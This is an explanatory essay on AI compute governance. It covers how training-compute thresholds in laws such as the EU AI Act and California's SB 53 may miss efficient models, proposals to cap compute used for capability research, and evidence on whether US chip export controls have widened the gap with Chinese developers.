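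The formula assumes that a new method helps every developer equally, which overstates the benefit to small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Leaders also keep some of their methods secret. This secrecy and the smaller gains at small scale make the true lag longer than the table suggests, while copying from a leader's models makes it shorter.

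The leader can sometimes use its head start for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers so heavily that a better model doesn't help defenders much.

### Legal thresholds that count operations

Several laws use the size of a training run to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. So did the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025.

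Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using these thresholds only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would require notification and closer study, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needs.

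A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

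The first two rows are 90% ranges and the third gives median forecasts. An agency that could examine 15 models a year could keep up with the relative threshold, but would probably fall behind with either fixed threshold. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

The forecast also roughly indicates how fast the number of capable developers might grow. Lowering the training compute threshold tenfold slightly more than doubles the number of models above it. If developers' budgets are spread out in the same way, a sixfold annual fall in the operations needed for a capability would nearly double the number of developers able to reach it each year. Four capable developers would become about seven after one year and fourteen after two, even if nobody's budget grew. The number of models is a poor proxy for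 the number of developers, though, since one company can train several models.

Fixed compute thresholds can also miss highly capable models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes training after the pretraining stage, and quotes Anthropic as writing that many of the models used "considerably less".

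A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of that year's models from one of the two leading developers. Anthropic may still be subject to California's SB 53, because the law applies to any company that has trained even one model above the threshold, with the heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in revenue. But the law would not require Anthropic to publish a report before releasing a model below the threshold.

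Kaplan said "most", so the strongest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that with newer methods an equally capable model would take about 10²⁶. Nesov is an outsider, and Kaplan says outsiders' estimates of Claude's training have usually been too high.

The EU's lower threshold would cover any model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but equally capable models may soon fall below it. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations today would take only 10²⁵ a year from now. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

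A lower compute threshold costs more to enforce and affects more companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former Trump adviser, opposes a 10²⁵ cutoff in proposed federal rules because rich companies could absorb the expense more easily than small ones. According to the article, leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff. By Kaplan's figures, most Claude models took less than ten times the cutoff and may have been below it.

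A relative threshold avoids some of these faults but needs an accurate figure for the largest run. Suppose the largest run took 2 × 10²⁶ operations but regulators believe it took 10²⁷. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 10²⁶ instead of 2 × 10²⁵, and every model trained with an amount of compute between those two figures would be missed. The rule would work only if developers reported their training compute to the regulator.

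### Caps on compute for AI research

Another option is to limit how much computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, regardless of the size of its largest training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that each company use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors inside the company would check the totals. They would not have to judge whether each project was really about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. It would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research if its rivals could read it. Requiring companies to use 100% of their compute for customers would amount to a complete pause.

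Five per cent of a frontier developer's computing power is still a large amount. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and five per cent of that is 85,000, slightly more than Horinger has now and enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. The cap would slow progress mainly by leaving far less computing power for the experiments that improve the next model.

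Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies reorganise to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI development, and they would ignore activities that need very little compute. The simplest rule would count everything a company does as capability research, but it would restrict safety research and public access.

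Regulators would also need data that companies have rarely shared. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures.

A company under a cap may also be able to catch up suddenly. Larsen and colleagues point out that it still has its chips and can switch them back to research if it breaks the rule or when the cap ends. If it had spent 60% of its compute on capability research before the cap limited it to 5%, switching back would immediately increase its research compute twelvefold. Larsen and colleagues argue that the time gained can still be worth having, especially if regulators lift the cap gradually.

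An American research cap wouldn't directly slow Moonshot or DeepSeek. For those companies, the United States relies on export controls.

### Whether export controls have widened the gap with China

The controls seem to have held back China's supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces roughly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, leaving a total gap of about 100-fold.

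Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has to discard many of the chips it makes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, attributes this only partly to export controls, and also to immature production methods and the difficulty of making such large chips. Huawei's shipments of AI chips were still expected to rise from 507,000 in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, calculated that if the United States relaxed them and exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would equal about 37 Horingers.

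Chinese companies' own behaviour also suggests that the controls matter. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, but has no current plans to train on them. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for the same type of chip at Horinger, these chips would have about as much computing power as 78,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States.

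It is much less clear that the controls have widened the gap in ability. Chinese developers' lag fell from 18 months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released five months after the controls began, to an average of about six months for later record-setting models. By the formula above, a 200-fold gap in compute would imply a lag of about 20 months, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in other ways.

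Nobody outside China knows how much computing power its developers can use. Besides Huawei's chips, they have chips bought before the export controls, smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't tell how companies are evading its rules unless it makes suppliers check who their customers are.

Critics of the controls think they have encouraged China to build an independent industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to the rise of efficient open-weight models and reports that developers have begun using Chinese chips to train models as well as run them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans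 large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the move to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America. Huang isn't a neutral judge, because Nvidia loses sales to Huawei.

Chinese developers might have caught up even sooner without the controls, so the narrowing lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. But the lag averages seven months, so the controls can't have added more than about seven months unless Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead. The evidence fits a delay of a few months better than one of several years.

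### When controls make a difference

Export controls take time to work because developers keep the chips they already have. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power, and one quadruples its supply each year while the other can buy no more chips. The first will have twice as much computing power as the second after six months and four times as much after a year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year for both, the restricted developer will be 2.6 months behind after six months and 5.2 months behind after a year. A government that waits for the first model to cross a threshold before restricting chips will therefore do little to delay a rival that is three months from crossing it.

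The same controls could make a joint pause more useful if they started early enough. If a year of tighter controls added 5.2 months to Moonshot's 93-day lag, the longest delay American developers could achieve by pausing together would rise from about three months to about eight.

Monitoring also works best while training a dangerous model takes a huge data centre. Suppose inspectors track every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a site just below the 10,000 limit could train such a model in 90 days after about eight months of progress. Lowering the limit to 1,000 extends those eight months to almost two years, but gives inspectors many more sites to watch. A developer could also reach 10²⁶ operations without any gain in efficiency by running just under 10,000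 chips for a year.

The commenter backslashN thought Kaplan's disclosure was bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored sites might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that a global pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If such an ability takes 10²⁷ operations rather than 10²⁶, inspectors have about 15 months longer.

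Control over training chips loses most of its effect once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability. People who download the model don't need to train anything, and they can run it on a tiny fraction of the chips its developer used for training. Limits on chips could still restrict how many copies someone runs at once, which matters for a large automated hacking campaign. But they would do very little to stop someone from asking a single copy for help with a pathogen.
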